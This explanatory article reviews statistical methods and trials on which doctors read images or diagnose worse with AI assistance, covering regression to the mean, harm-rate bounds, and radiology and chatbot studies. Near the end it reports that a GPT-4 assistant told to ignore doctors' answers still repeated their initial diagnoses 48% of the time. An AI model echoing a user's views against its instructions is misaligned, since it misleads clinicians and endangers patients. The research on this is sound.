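In split sampling, the researcher ranks users on one set of unassisted cases and uses a different set to calculate the effect of assistance, as in the last two columns of the table. This removes V from the numerator. When Yu and colleagues applied split sampling to their radiologists, the slope was not significant, though it had been highly significant in the naive analysis.

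The V in the denominator remains and causes attenuation, making a real relationship look weaker than it is. In the simulation, T/(T + V) is 0.32, so the estimated slope would average only 32% of the true slope. Dividing the estimate by 0.32 corrects this on average but makes its margin of error about three times as wide.

Split sampling also leaves fewer cases for each measurement. If each user has only 30 unassisted cases, using 15 to measure skill and 15 to measure the effect cuts that 32% to 19%. Yu and colleagues reduced this loss by rotating the cases, so that each one in turn helped to measure the effect while the rest were used to measure skill. The method also works only if chance errors on different cases are independent. They aren't if, for example, a reader was unwell for the whole unassisted session, which would lower her scores in both halves of the split.

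### Shrinkage

Regression to the mean also affects anyone whom a study picks out as harmed. The users with the biggest apparent losses are partly the unluckiest, and most will look better on a second test. Shrinkage allows for this in advance by pulling each person's result towards the group average. Yu and colleagues used a formula equivalent to this one:

shrunken effect = group average + w × (observed effect − group average)

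w = true variance ÷ (true variance + standard error²)

True variance is how much the real effects differ between people. Suppose the effects average +4 points with a standard deviation of 4, so that about 16% of users are harmed. One user scores 10 points lower with the AI. If she handled 30 cases per condition, w is 0.13 and her shrunken effect is +2.2 points. Her bad result raises the probability that she is harmed from 16% to 28%, but the AI is still more likely to help her. If she handled 512 cases per condition, w is 0.72, her shrunken effect is −6.1 points, and she is almost certainly harmed.

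Shrinkage makes individual estimates more accurate on average, but it misses people who were harmed. With 30 cases per condition, a user whose true effect is −10 points will typically get a shrunken estimate of about +2. Counting users with negative estimates is misleading with or without shrinkage. In this example, 16% of users have a negative true effect, but about 36% would have a negative raw estimate and only 0.3% a negative shrunken one. The fitted distribution of true effects gives a better estimate of how many users are harmed, although it depends on the distribution having roughly the assumed shape.

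The true variance is hard to estimate. Researchers subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed effects. In the example, the observed variance is about 123 and chance accounts for 107 of it, which leaves about 16. With 100 users, the observed variance has a standard error of about 17, so the study couldn't rule out that the AI affects everyone equally.

A study can also test whether people really differ by measuring each person's effect twice, on separate cases, and checking whether the two results correlate across people. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* did this for a nutritional supplement, but with only 15 participants, a correlation had to be at least 0.44 to count as significant. For the AI users in the example, the expected correlation is 0.13 with 30 cases per condition in each measurement, and a study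 would need roughly 360 users to have a good chance of detecting it. With 512 cases per condition, the expected correlation rises to 0.72, and about a dozen users would be enough.

### How many decisions did the AI spoil?

A study's group averages are enough to put limits on the share of decisions (not of users) that would have been right without the AI but were wrong with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the general version of this quantity the fraction negatively affected.

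Suppose people are right in 75% of cases without AI and 80% with it. The figures below are shares of all cases, and every row fits those two averages.

| | Right either way | Spoiled by the AI | Rescued by the AI | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest spoiled | 75% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Unrelated outcomes | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Most spoiled | 55% | 20% | 25% | 0% |

The share of spoiled decisions can't exceed 20%, because people were wrong in only 20% of cases with the AI. In general, it lies between

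max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Kallus proves that these bounds are the tightest possible without further information. A larger trial would estimate the two averages more precisely but would not narrow the range of 0 to 20%.

Knowing more about the cases can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose 70% of cases are routine, and people get 96% of them right without AI and 92% with it. On the other 30%, they get 26% right without AI and 52% with it. The overall averages are still 75% and 80%. The AI must have spoiled between 4% and 8% of routine decisions, and at most 26% of the others. Overall, it spoiled between 2.8% and 13.4% of decisions, so we now know that there was some harm.

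Kallus applied this method to data on job counselling for unemployed people in France. A switch from private to public counselling would have slightly increased the share who found work within six months. The averages alone were compatible with no harm to anyone. When Kallus accounted for participants' characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed rose above zero, even allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have harmed some people, but Kallus could not identify them from the data. Kallus suggests starting the search with the kinds of people for whom the average effect is negative.

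In *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, Liang and Wu (2025) prove that four groups are enough to get the tightest bounds on the harm rate if researchers sort cases by which result is easiest to predict: right without AI, wrong without it, right with it, or wrong with it. They choose the groups with one part of the data and estimate the bounds with another. Using many small groups is risky because the lower bound adds up the estimated harm in every group where the AI looks harmful, including groups where it looks harmful only by chance.

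Assumptions can also narrow the range. Hard cases tend to be hard with or without AI, so the two outcomes are probably not negatively correlated. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that the upper bound is then p₀(1 − p₁), which is 15% in the example instead of 20%. If an expert judges that the correlation lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the paper's formula gives a range of about 3% to 10%, but comparing separate groups cannot test that judgement.

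When outcomes have several grades, the bounds on the share of people harmed can be very wide. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) reanalyses a stroke trial in which the new treatment improved average results at every cut-off. The data were still compatible with the treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 62% of patients. Adding an untestable assumption about how each patient's outcomes with and without the treatment are related lowered the maximum only to 49%.

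The calculation is easier for some AI systems, such as those that give an expert a shortlist and require her to choose from it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies these systems. If the shortlist omits the right answer, an expert who would have found it alone will get the case wrong. If researchers also assume that a shortlist containing the right answer never causes an expert to miss it, the share of spoiled decisions equals the share of cases that experts get right alone but whose right answer is missing from the shortlist. They can estimate this share before anyone uses the system. No experiment can verify the assumption, because it is about what the same person would have done in another situation. A weaker assumption about average success rates can be tested, but it gives only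 a range for the share.

There is some dispute about whether "spoiled" decisions are a sensible measure of harm. If someone's answers are partly random, and on every case she has a 75% chance of being right without AI and an independent 80% chance with it, the AI "spoils" 15% of her decisions even though it improves her chances every time. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026), which is about medical treatments, offers another interpretation of the same bounds that avoids this problem. When that interpretation is applied to AI advice, the 20% means that even a perfect rule for when to show the advice could raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points over always showing it.

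### Searching for harmed subgroups

Because individual results are so noisy, researchers may look for harm in groups instead, such as junior staff, night staff or people who distrust AI. The more groups they test, the more likely they are to find harm that isn't there. If an AI has no effect on anyone and researchers test 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result and a 40% chance of finding at least one significant loss.

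The group with the worst result will also look worse than it is. If 200 users all truly gain four points, and a study tests each on 30 cases per condition and divides them at random into 20 groups of ten, the group with the lowest average will typically show a loss of about two points.

Yu and colleagues tested whether unassisted skill predicted the effect of assistance for each of 15 X-ray findings. Three of the relationships were significant individually, but none remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Such a correction also makes real harm in a small group harder to detect. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a planned correction when a manufacturer makes claims about several subsets of patients. It does not ask for enough cases to test every subset when there are no such claims, so a study that follows the guidance could easily miss harm in one of them.

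Researchers can reduce the risk of false findings by naming a few groups before they see the data, and by testing whether the effect differs between groups. A significant loss among junior staff and no significant change among senior staff does not show that the effect differs between the two. Researchers who search many groups can look for harmed ones in half of the data and test only those candidates in the other half. A chance loss is unlikely to appear in both halves, but each half has fewer people and cases, so a modest real loss may not appear in both either.

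## Which doctors read medical images worse with AI?

Medical imaging is a good field for finding users whom AI harms, because researchers can show many doctors the same images with and without it. An early paper, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), concluded that computer aids harm the most skilled readers. It reanalysed a British trial of the R2 ImageChecker M1000, a program approved by US regulators in 1998 that marks suspicious areas on mammograms.

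In a trial published in 2004, Taylor and colleagues asked 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians to decide which women to recall for further tests. Each reader read the same 180 mammograms twice, once with the program's marks and once without, in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer. The trial found no significant average change in sensitivity or specificity, and no evidence that the program affected able and less able readers differently.

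Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses were cancelling out. They scored each reader's skill without the program as sensitivity + specificity − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the program. They then fitted one regression model to the unaided readings and another to the aided ones. Each model gave the probability that a reader of a given skill would recall a patient with a cancer of a given difficulty, and the difference between the two probabilities was the estimated effect of the program.

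The six readers who scored at least 0.65 lost 14.5 percentage points of sensitivity with the program on the 15 cancers that at least half of all readers had missed (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). That is about 13 more missed cancers in 89 readings, or roughly two per reader. The other 44 readers gained 1.6 points on the 45 easier cancers (interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra detections in 1,977 readings, less than one per reader.

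### Did the program really harm the best readers?

Povyakalo and colleagues called their analysis exploratory and chose the groups after seeing the results. They plotted the estimated effects, saw that losses seemed to begin at a skill score of about 0.65, and divided the groups there. They then confirmed the loss by comparing raw sensitivities in the same data. The confidence interval doesn't account for that search, so it is too narrow.

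Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. The same unaided readings placed the six readers in the top group and served as the baseline for measuring their loss. The table shows sensitivity without the program and the program's own detection rate.

| | 45 easier cancers (%) | 15 harder cancers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six most skilled readers | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Other 44 readers | 89.8 | 29.3 |
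| Program alone | 82.2 | 26.7 |

On the harder cancers, the six led the others by 11 points. If that lead were pure luck, a second reading would have wiped it out even without the program. Some of it was presumably skill, so luck is unlikely to explain a full 11 points of the loss. But the confidence interval starts at 3.4 points, so luck would only have to explain a few points for the remaining loss to be statistically insignificant. (Choosing the hard cancers by unaided misses should have had the opposite effect, since some of them would look easier on any second reading.)

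The researchers anticipated this objection. They thought regression to the mean had little influence because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). This reply is weak because, with only 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is hardly evidence of no link. Sensitivity is also one of the two components of the skill score, so a lucky run of detections raises both. Split sampling would have addressed the objection better.

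It is also unclear why the program would have harmed these readers. It marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so perhaps the best readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. If so, their losses should be concentrated among the unmarked cancers, but Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect for those cancers as a group. Their model's largest estimated loss, 43 points, was for correctly marked cancers at the skill level of the single top-scoring reader.

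Some of their other work does support the reassurance explanation. In two studies, they gave radiologists sets of mammograms that included many cancers the program had marked wrongly or not at all, and the radiologists detected significantly fewer cancers with the program than without it. This is decent evidence that the program could make readers miss cancers, but the evidence that it mainly harmed the best readers is much weaker. The reanalysis also covered only sensitivity, so the six may have made up for some of their missed cancers by recalling fewer healthy women.

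### A larger test with 140 radiologists

Yu and colleagues used many more doctors and a newer system to test whether skill predicts harm. Their 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. With assistance, they also saw probabilities from CheXpert, a neural network published in 2019. A radiologist's error was the distance between her probability and the average answer of five experienced chest specialists. A positive effect of assistance means her error fell.

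After shrinkage, the effects on individual radiologists ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points, and those for the middle half spanned 0.8 points. This spread is fairly wide, given that unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.9 to +5.6 points.

The average effect was close to zero, so many individual estimates were negative. Yu and colleagues split the radiologists at the median and found an average effect of +0.47 in the upper half and −0.36 in the lower half. Any list of numbers split at its own median will show a difference, so although this one was highly significant, it is weak evidence that the radiologists differed. The spread that remains after shrinkage is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many were harmed because, as explained earlier, counting negative shrunken estimates gives a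 misleading answer.

The losses seem to have come mostly from false alarms. Averaged over the 15 findings, individual effects on sensitivity ranged from +1.9 to +11.8 percentage points, so even the lowest was a gain. Effects on specificity ranged from −4.0 to +3.1 points. A radiologist who got worse with AI in this experiment was therefore probably reporting disease that the specialists did not see. In the mammography result, by contrast, good readers missed cancers.

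### Could anyone have predicted who would lose?

Yu and colleagues first used each radiologist's years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools to predict who would benefit more from AI. They had this information for 136 of the 140 radiologists. They trained a model on half of the 136, used it to make predictions about the other half, and then swapped the halves.

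The predictions didn't separate the radiologists who benefited more from those who benefited less. The average effect was +0.09 points for those predicted to benefit less and +0.07 for those predicted to benefit more. A perfect predictor would have produced two groups whose averages differed by about 0.83 points. None of the three facts predicted the effect on its own either. Experience with AI tools seemed to matter for one finding, fluid in the lungs, but not after a correction for the number of tests. Each group average had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a weak predictor is still possible, but the results count against simple rules such as keeping AI away from senior staff.

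Skill looked like a much better predictor in the naive analysis mentioned earlier, where each extra point of unassisted error appeared to bring 0.357 points of benefit, but the link was no longer statistically significant under split sampling. The table shows the average effect in five bands of unassisted error, calculated both ways.

| Unassisted error | Effect, same cases used twice | Effect with split sampling | 95% interval with split sampling |
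|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (best performance) | −1.15 | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.21 |
| Second | +0.08 | −0.21 | −0.43 to 0.02 |
| Middle | +0.66 | +0.59 | 0.29 to 0.88 |
| Fourth | +0.98 | +0.30 | −0.49 to 1.09 |
| Highest (worst performance) | +0.41 | −0.42 | −2.18 to 1.13 |

In the naive column, the best radiologists lose more than a point, which seems to confirm what Povyakalo and colleagues claimed. With separate cases, most of that loss disappears, and the rest could easily be chance. In the third column, middling radiologists may gain while the others do not. A straight-line test would miss this pattern, but five bands with such wide intervals are not enough to establish it.

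The AI also did little to change which doctors were most accurate. A doctor's error without AI strongly predicted their error with it, which rose from 8.0 points in the best band to 14.9 in the worst.

These results don't directly contradict the mammography reanalysis. Povyakalo and colleagues reported a loss among skilled readers on hard cancers, a combination Yu and colleagues did not test. The tasks and the form of the advice also differed. But the chest X-ray experiment had 140 radiologists, while the mammography result is based on six. The X-ray experiment also shows how easily the naive method can produce a loss among the best readers.

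### How the AI's own errors affected radiologists

The AI's accuracy on a case predicted the effect of assistance far better than anything about the radiologist did.

| Distance between the AI's probability and the specialists' (points) | Effect of assistance |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

About four fifths of the readings are in the first row. Fewer than two in a thousand are in the last, so its estimate of −16.8 is rough, with a 95% interval from −24.3 to −9.4. The average effect was small partly because radiologists gained a little on most cases and lost more on the minority where the AI was far off.

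The direction of the error mattered too. All errors above 80 points were overestimates, in which CheXpert was nearly certain of a finding that the specialists thought unlikely. When CheXpert overestimated by 20 to 40 points, radiologists lost 2.9 points, but when it underestimated by the same amount, they gained 2.7. This fits the losses in specificity.

The table may reflect more than how radiologists respond to bad advice. Yu and colleagues used CheXpert's real predictions, so its worst errors came with particular images, which may have been unusual in ways that also affected radiologists. They warn against drawing conclusions about how radiologists think from these figures, and suggest that future experiments assign the AI's predictions artificially. The pattern also ran the other way for two of the 15 findings, bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus).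 They found no clear trend when they measured how well radiologists ranked sick patients above healthy ones, which ignores whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall.

Yu and colleagues note several other limits of their study. Because they randomised the order of the conditions, they could not tell whether radiologists got better at using the AI over time. The AI gave only probabilities, and marking areas of the image as well might have helped radiologists spot its mistakes. It also gave all 15 probabilities at once, so a wrong number for one finding could have influenced a radiologist's answer for another. Since they found no reliable predictor, they suggest measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it.

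### How radiologists combined the AI's view with their own

The data came from a larger experiment with 227 radiologists on how people use AI predictions, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The paper's main analysis covers two broad radiological findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

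On these findings, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to those predictions but were no more accurate on average. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, and made them worse when it was unsure. An ideal reasoner would not do worse on average in either situation, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake that radiologists were making. They fitted this equation:

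log-odds with AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds without AI)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the finding is present, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the AI evidence she doesn't already have. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.87, and radiologists treated the AI's evidence as entirely independent of their own. Versions in which they allowed for the overlap fitted significantly worse. So radiologists seem both to ignore the overlap (correlation neglect) and to give the AI too little weight.

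In an invented example, a condition affects 20% of patients, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the probability at 10%. The AI then gives 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, which is about 2.7 times the starting odds. Taken alone, that is evidence for disease, and if the radiologist treated it as completely new, she would raise her estimate from 10% to 23%. With a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to about 12.5%. But the AI's estimate may reflect a shadow that she has already examined and dismissed, in which case she should not change her estimate.

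In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which probably limited the damage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone cannot make decisions worse, although ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own can.

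They also sorted the radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap should affect them. In 25% of assessments, the AI should help even a radiologist who ignores the overlap, and error fell by 11.1 points. In 22%, the AI should move such a radiologist in the wrong direction, and error rose by 4.3 points. In the other 54%, the theory makes no firm prediction, and error rose by 3.3 points. Weighted by share of assessments, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

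Regression to the mean could have exaggerated the contrast in this comparison, because the sorting depends partly on each radiologist's unaided answer, which is also the baseline for measuring the change. It could also have exaggerated their result that AI harms radiologists who are already confident that a finding is absent. The result about unsure predictions doesn't have this problem, because its sorting depends only on the AI's output.

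This work suggests that whether AI makes radiologists worse depends more on the type of case than on the type of doctor. When Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two weights separately for each radiologist, the results centred on the group's values. If most radiologists share the same habit, the AI will mislead most of them on the same sort of X-ray, and whether a particular radiologist does worse with it may depend a good deal on which patients she sees. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

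### Are inexperienced readers more at risk?

Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict the effect of assistance, but other researchers have found that inexperienced readers follow wrong advice more often. Both findings can be true, because inexperienced readers may also follow correct advice more often.

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

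| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

After a wrong suggestion from the AI, even very experienced radiologists were far less accurate, and inexperienced ones were rarely right. But the study did not compare them with radiologists working without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. The results therefore show which radiologists are easily misled, but not which ones read images worse with AI than without it.

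By a rough calculation, with 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the inexperienced group would score about 62% over the 40 mammograms and the very experienced group about 71%. The advice harmed each group only if it would have scored higher than that alone. If the very experienced radiologists are much better unaided, they could lose more, even though they resist wrong advice better. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time is also a harsh test, and a more accurate one would mislead both groups less often.

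Wrong advice may mislead readers partly by changing where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the images less often and for less time. This fits the model by Chen and colleagues, in which advice stops people from searching, but it doesn't show whether the AI harmed anyone over a normal mix of cases.

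*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) cannot show which doctors would accept a wrong reading from an AI, because it included only X-rays that the AI read correctly. In the experiment, 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments looked at 20 chest X-rays. They first said whether they saw a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), then saw the output of hChestXR, a commercial AI program. In 211 of 339 answers where a doctor had missed a subtle pneumothorax, the doctor requested a CT scan after the program flagged it. Doctors at every level of seniority requested more scans after seeing the output.

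The 2026 pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system with real errors. The system, a cell detector based on a 2019 design, was very accurate on about half of the 20 tissue images and made substantial errors on the rest. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with its help, which were closer to the truth on average than their unaided estimates. But 38 of the estimates (about 7%) moved from the correct side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side, while only 29 moved the other way. The share on the correct side therefore fell by 1.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

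Experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's figure, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. The AI improved estimates on average, so these experts may have missed some of the benefit by relying on it less. Time pressure made everyone rely on the AI more. It did not make experts switch to a worse estimate more often, but when they did, the estimate was further from the truth.

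The experiment was not designed to identify individuals harmed by AI, and 20 images per expert were too few to do so reliably. At least 12% of estimates crossed the threshold in one direction or the other, so the standard error of one expert's effect is about 8 percentage points. Practice could also explain part of the average improvement, since everyone worked without AI first.

*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for furcation defects, which are areas of bone loss where the roots of a tooth divide. One group worked without AI, another saw the AI's findings drawn on the X-ray, and a third read them as text.

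The group without AI was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the group shown drawings and 84.4% for the group shown text. Yesil concludes that the software degraded performance, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with either a moderate loss or no loss. Students who saw drawings agreed with wrong advice significantly more often on certain difficult teeth. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect among inexperienced radiologists, but an effect limited to certain teeth could be a chance result of testing many. Faculty members who saw the drawings reported less confidence afterward than students did, possibly because the faculty had noticed the AI's mistakes. Because each participant was in only one group, the trial cannot show which individuals were harmed.

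## Which doctors and patients do worse with a chatbot?

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, whereas image-reading software gives every doctor the same output for the same scan. A chatbot user can therefore cause a mistake, for example by leaving out a symptom. But chatbots also usually give reasons for their answers, which may help the user spot a mistake.

In most trials of unaltered chatbots, doctors on average did better with the chatbot than without it, or about the same. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors did worse than doctors given good advice, but that doesn't show they did worse than they would have alone. The clearest case of a whole group doing worse comes from an experiment with members of the public.

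### Physicians who received planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wanted to. Twenty-two physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

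Three doctors graded the answers, including the reasoning and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with flawed advice also chose the correct diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

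Only three of the six vignettes contained errors, so the loss on those three was presumably about twice as large, or 23 to 28 points. It was probably even larger for physicians who looked at the advice, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Everyone in this trial worked with AI, so these losses are only relative to good advice. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a group without AI. The 58 physicians who completed it had also received AI training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%.

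Physicians whose advice was wrong half the time scored far higher than physicians without AI in the earlier trial, but the two trials may not be comparable. Physicians with good advice scored 13.5 points higher in the later trial, perhaps because its vignettes were easier. Adding 13.5 points to the unassisted score brings it only to about 56%, well below the 73.3% scored with the partly wrong advice. Even on the three vignettes with wrong advice, where the average would have been roughly 57% to 62%, the results show no clear sign of harm relative to working without AI.

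A 50% error rate is also unrealistically high for a chatbot that doctors would choose to use. If wrong advice lowers physicians' scores on a case by 23 to 28 points, a chatbot that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower their average score by little more than one point compared with a perfect one. This assumes that they would check its advice just as carefully, and people may well become less careful when errors are rare.

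Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not a special tendency to trust AI. They are right that the trial can't separate the two. That would take another group of physicians who got the same errors from, say, a colleague or a textbook. If the errors hurt their performance just as much, "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the problem, and it would matter more how often chatbots are wrong compared with the sources they replace. But a chatbot's wrong advice can make a doctor do worse even if a textbook would have misled her equally.

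The team's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that planted errors don't always mislead physicians. All 72 physicians could consult recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the six vignettes contained errors. One group also saw warning signals about how reliable each recommendation was, and it scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the signals came from three other language models, so they gave physicians new information about which advice was wrong as well as a reason to check it.

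The abstract of the 2025 trial does not identify any type of physician as more vulnerable, and the trial was too small to detect anything but a large difference between types. For example, if the researchers had compared the more and less experienced halves of the physicians, the loss in one half would have had to be about 11 points larger than in the other to be statistically significant, judging by the width of the overall confidence interval.

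### Wrong labels that survived the evidence

The physicians in Pakistan never learned whether their diagnoses were right. In practice, doctors often see what happens to their patients, which should help them notice when an AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. The AI was a fictitious system that sorted patients into two types, not a chatbot.

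Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. The AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

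| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated (%) | 89 | 56 | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated (%) | 78 | 37 | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients much more often and still believed at the end that the drug worked better for those patients. Members of the public made the same mistake in an earlier version of the study.

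The physicians' choices made the mistake harder to notice. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison. The average ratings for these patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may therefore have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting how often untreated ones did.

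The wrong labels left some patients worse off in the first experiment. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, who got an effective drug less often.

It is less clear that the physicians did worse overall, because neither experiment included a group that saw no labels. Physicians in the first experiment treated about 72% of patients. If they would have treated the same share without labels, the AI changed which patients recovered but not how many. In the second experiment, physicians might have overrated the useless drug even without AI, since people often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. The labels can explain the 20-point gap between the two ratings, but not why both were far above zero.

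Physicians differed widely in how they responded. In the first experiment, the gap in treatment rates between the two types of patient averaged 34 percentage points, but its standard deviation across physicians was about 37 points. Some physicians must have followed the labels almost completely, while others probably ignored them. Neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

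Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Real doctors know more about a patient than a label, and they have more options than treating or not treating. The participants identified themselves as doctors on a survey platform. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and physicians might have taken the patients' outcomes more seriously if they had known that the AI was experimental.

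### Doctors with unaltered chatbots

When researchers plant errors, they decide how often the AI is wrong. Trials with an unaltered chatbot give a better idea of what happens when doctors use a real one, although most still use written cases. The best known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it took place in late 2023. It gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored about the same as the others, even though GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group.

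The estimated effect of access to GPT-4 was +2 points, with an interval from −4 to +8, so the trial rules out a large average loss but not a small one. The subgroup estimates were +0.5 points for senior doctors, +3 for residents, +5 for physicians who used the chatbot more than once a month, and −0.5 for those who used it less. None of these is distinguishable from zero. Since each physician worked either with GPT-4 or without it, the trial can't show whether any individual did worse with it.

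A trial run about a year later with the same vignettes can show losses on individual cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used a GPT-4 chatbot set up to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

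The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. Those who saw it first scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI assistance.

Everett and colleagues also gave a separate score, from 0 to 4, for the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, the parts of an answer that would most directly affect a patient. Among the doctors who answered first, this score rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13, since all but one of the falls were by a single point.

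The AI may not have caused all 12 drops in score. Graders reconciled their scores only when the scores differed by more than two points on a case, so a drop of one point could reflect inconsistent grading. Doctors might also have changed some answers, for better or worse, if they had taken a second look without AI, but no group did this.

The 43 doctors also completed only 3.4 cases each on average, far too few to tell whether any one of them did worse with the AI. Because they answered alone first, their results would miss any harm from investigating less. But the doctors who saw the AI first scored about ten points above the unassisted baseline, which suggests that any such harm was small compared with the benefit, at least on written cases that already include all the information.

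Seeing the AI's advice first seems to have helped doctors with the final diagnosis and next steps, where they scored 8.9 points higher than the doctors who answered first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors tend to defer more to AI advice when they see it before forming their own view, but deferring to this AI was mostly a good idea.

The AI's behaviour may also explain part of the difference, since an AI that repeats a doctor's mistakes has fewer chances to correct them. The researchers had told it to ignore the doctor's answer when forming its own. But in a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

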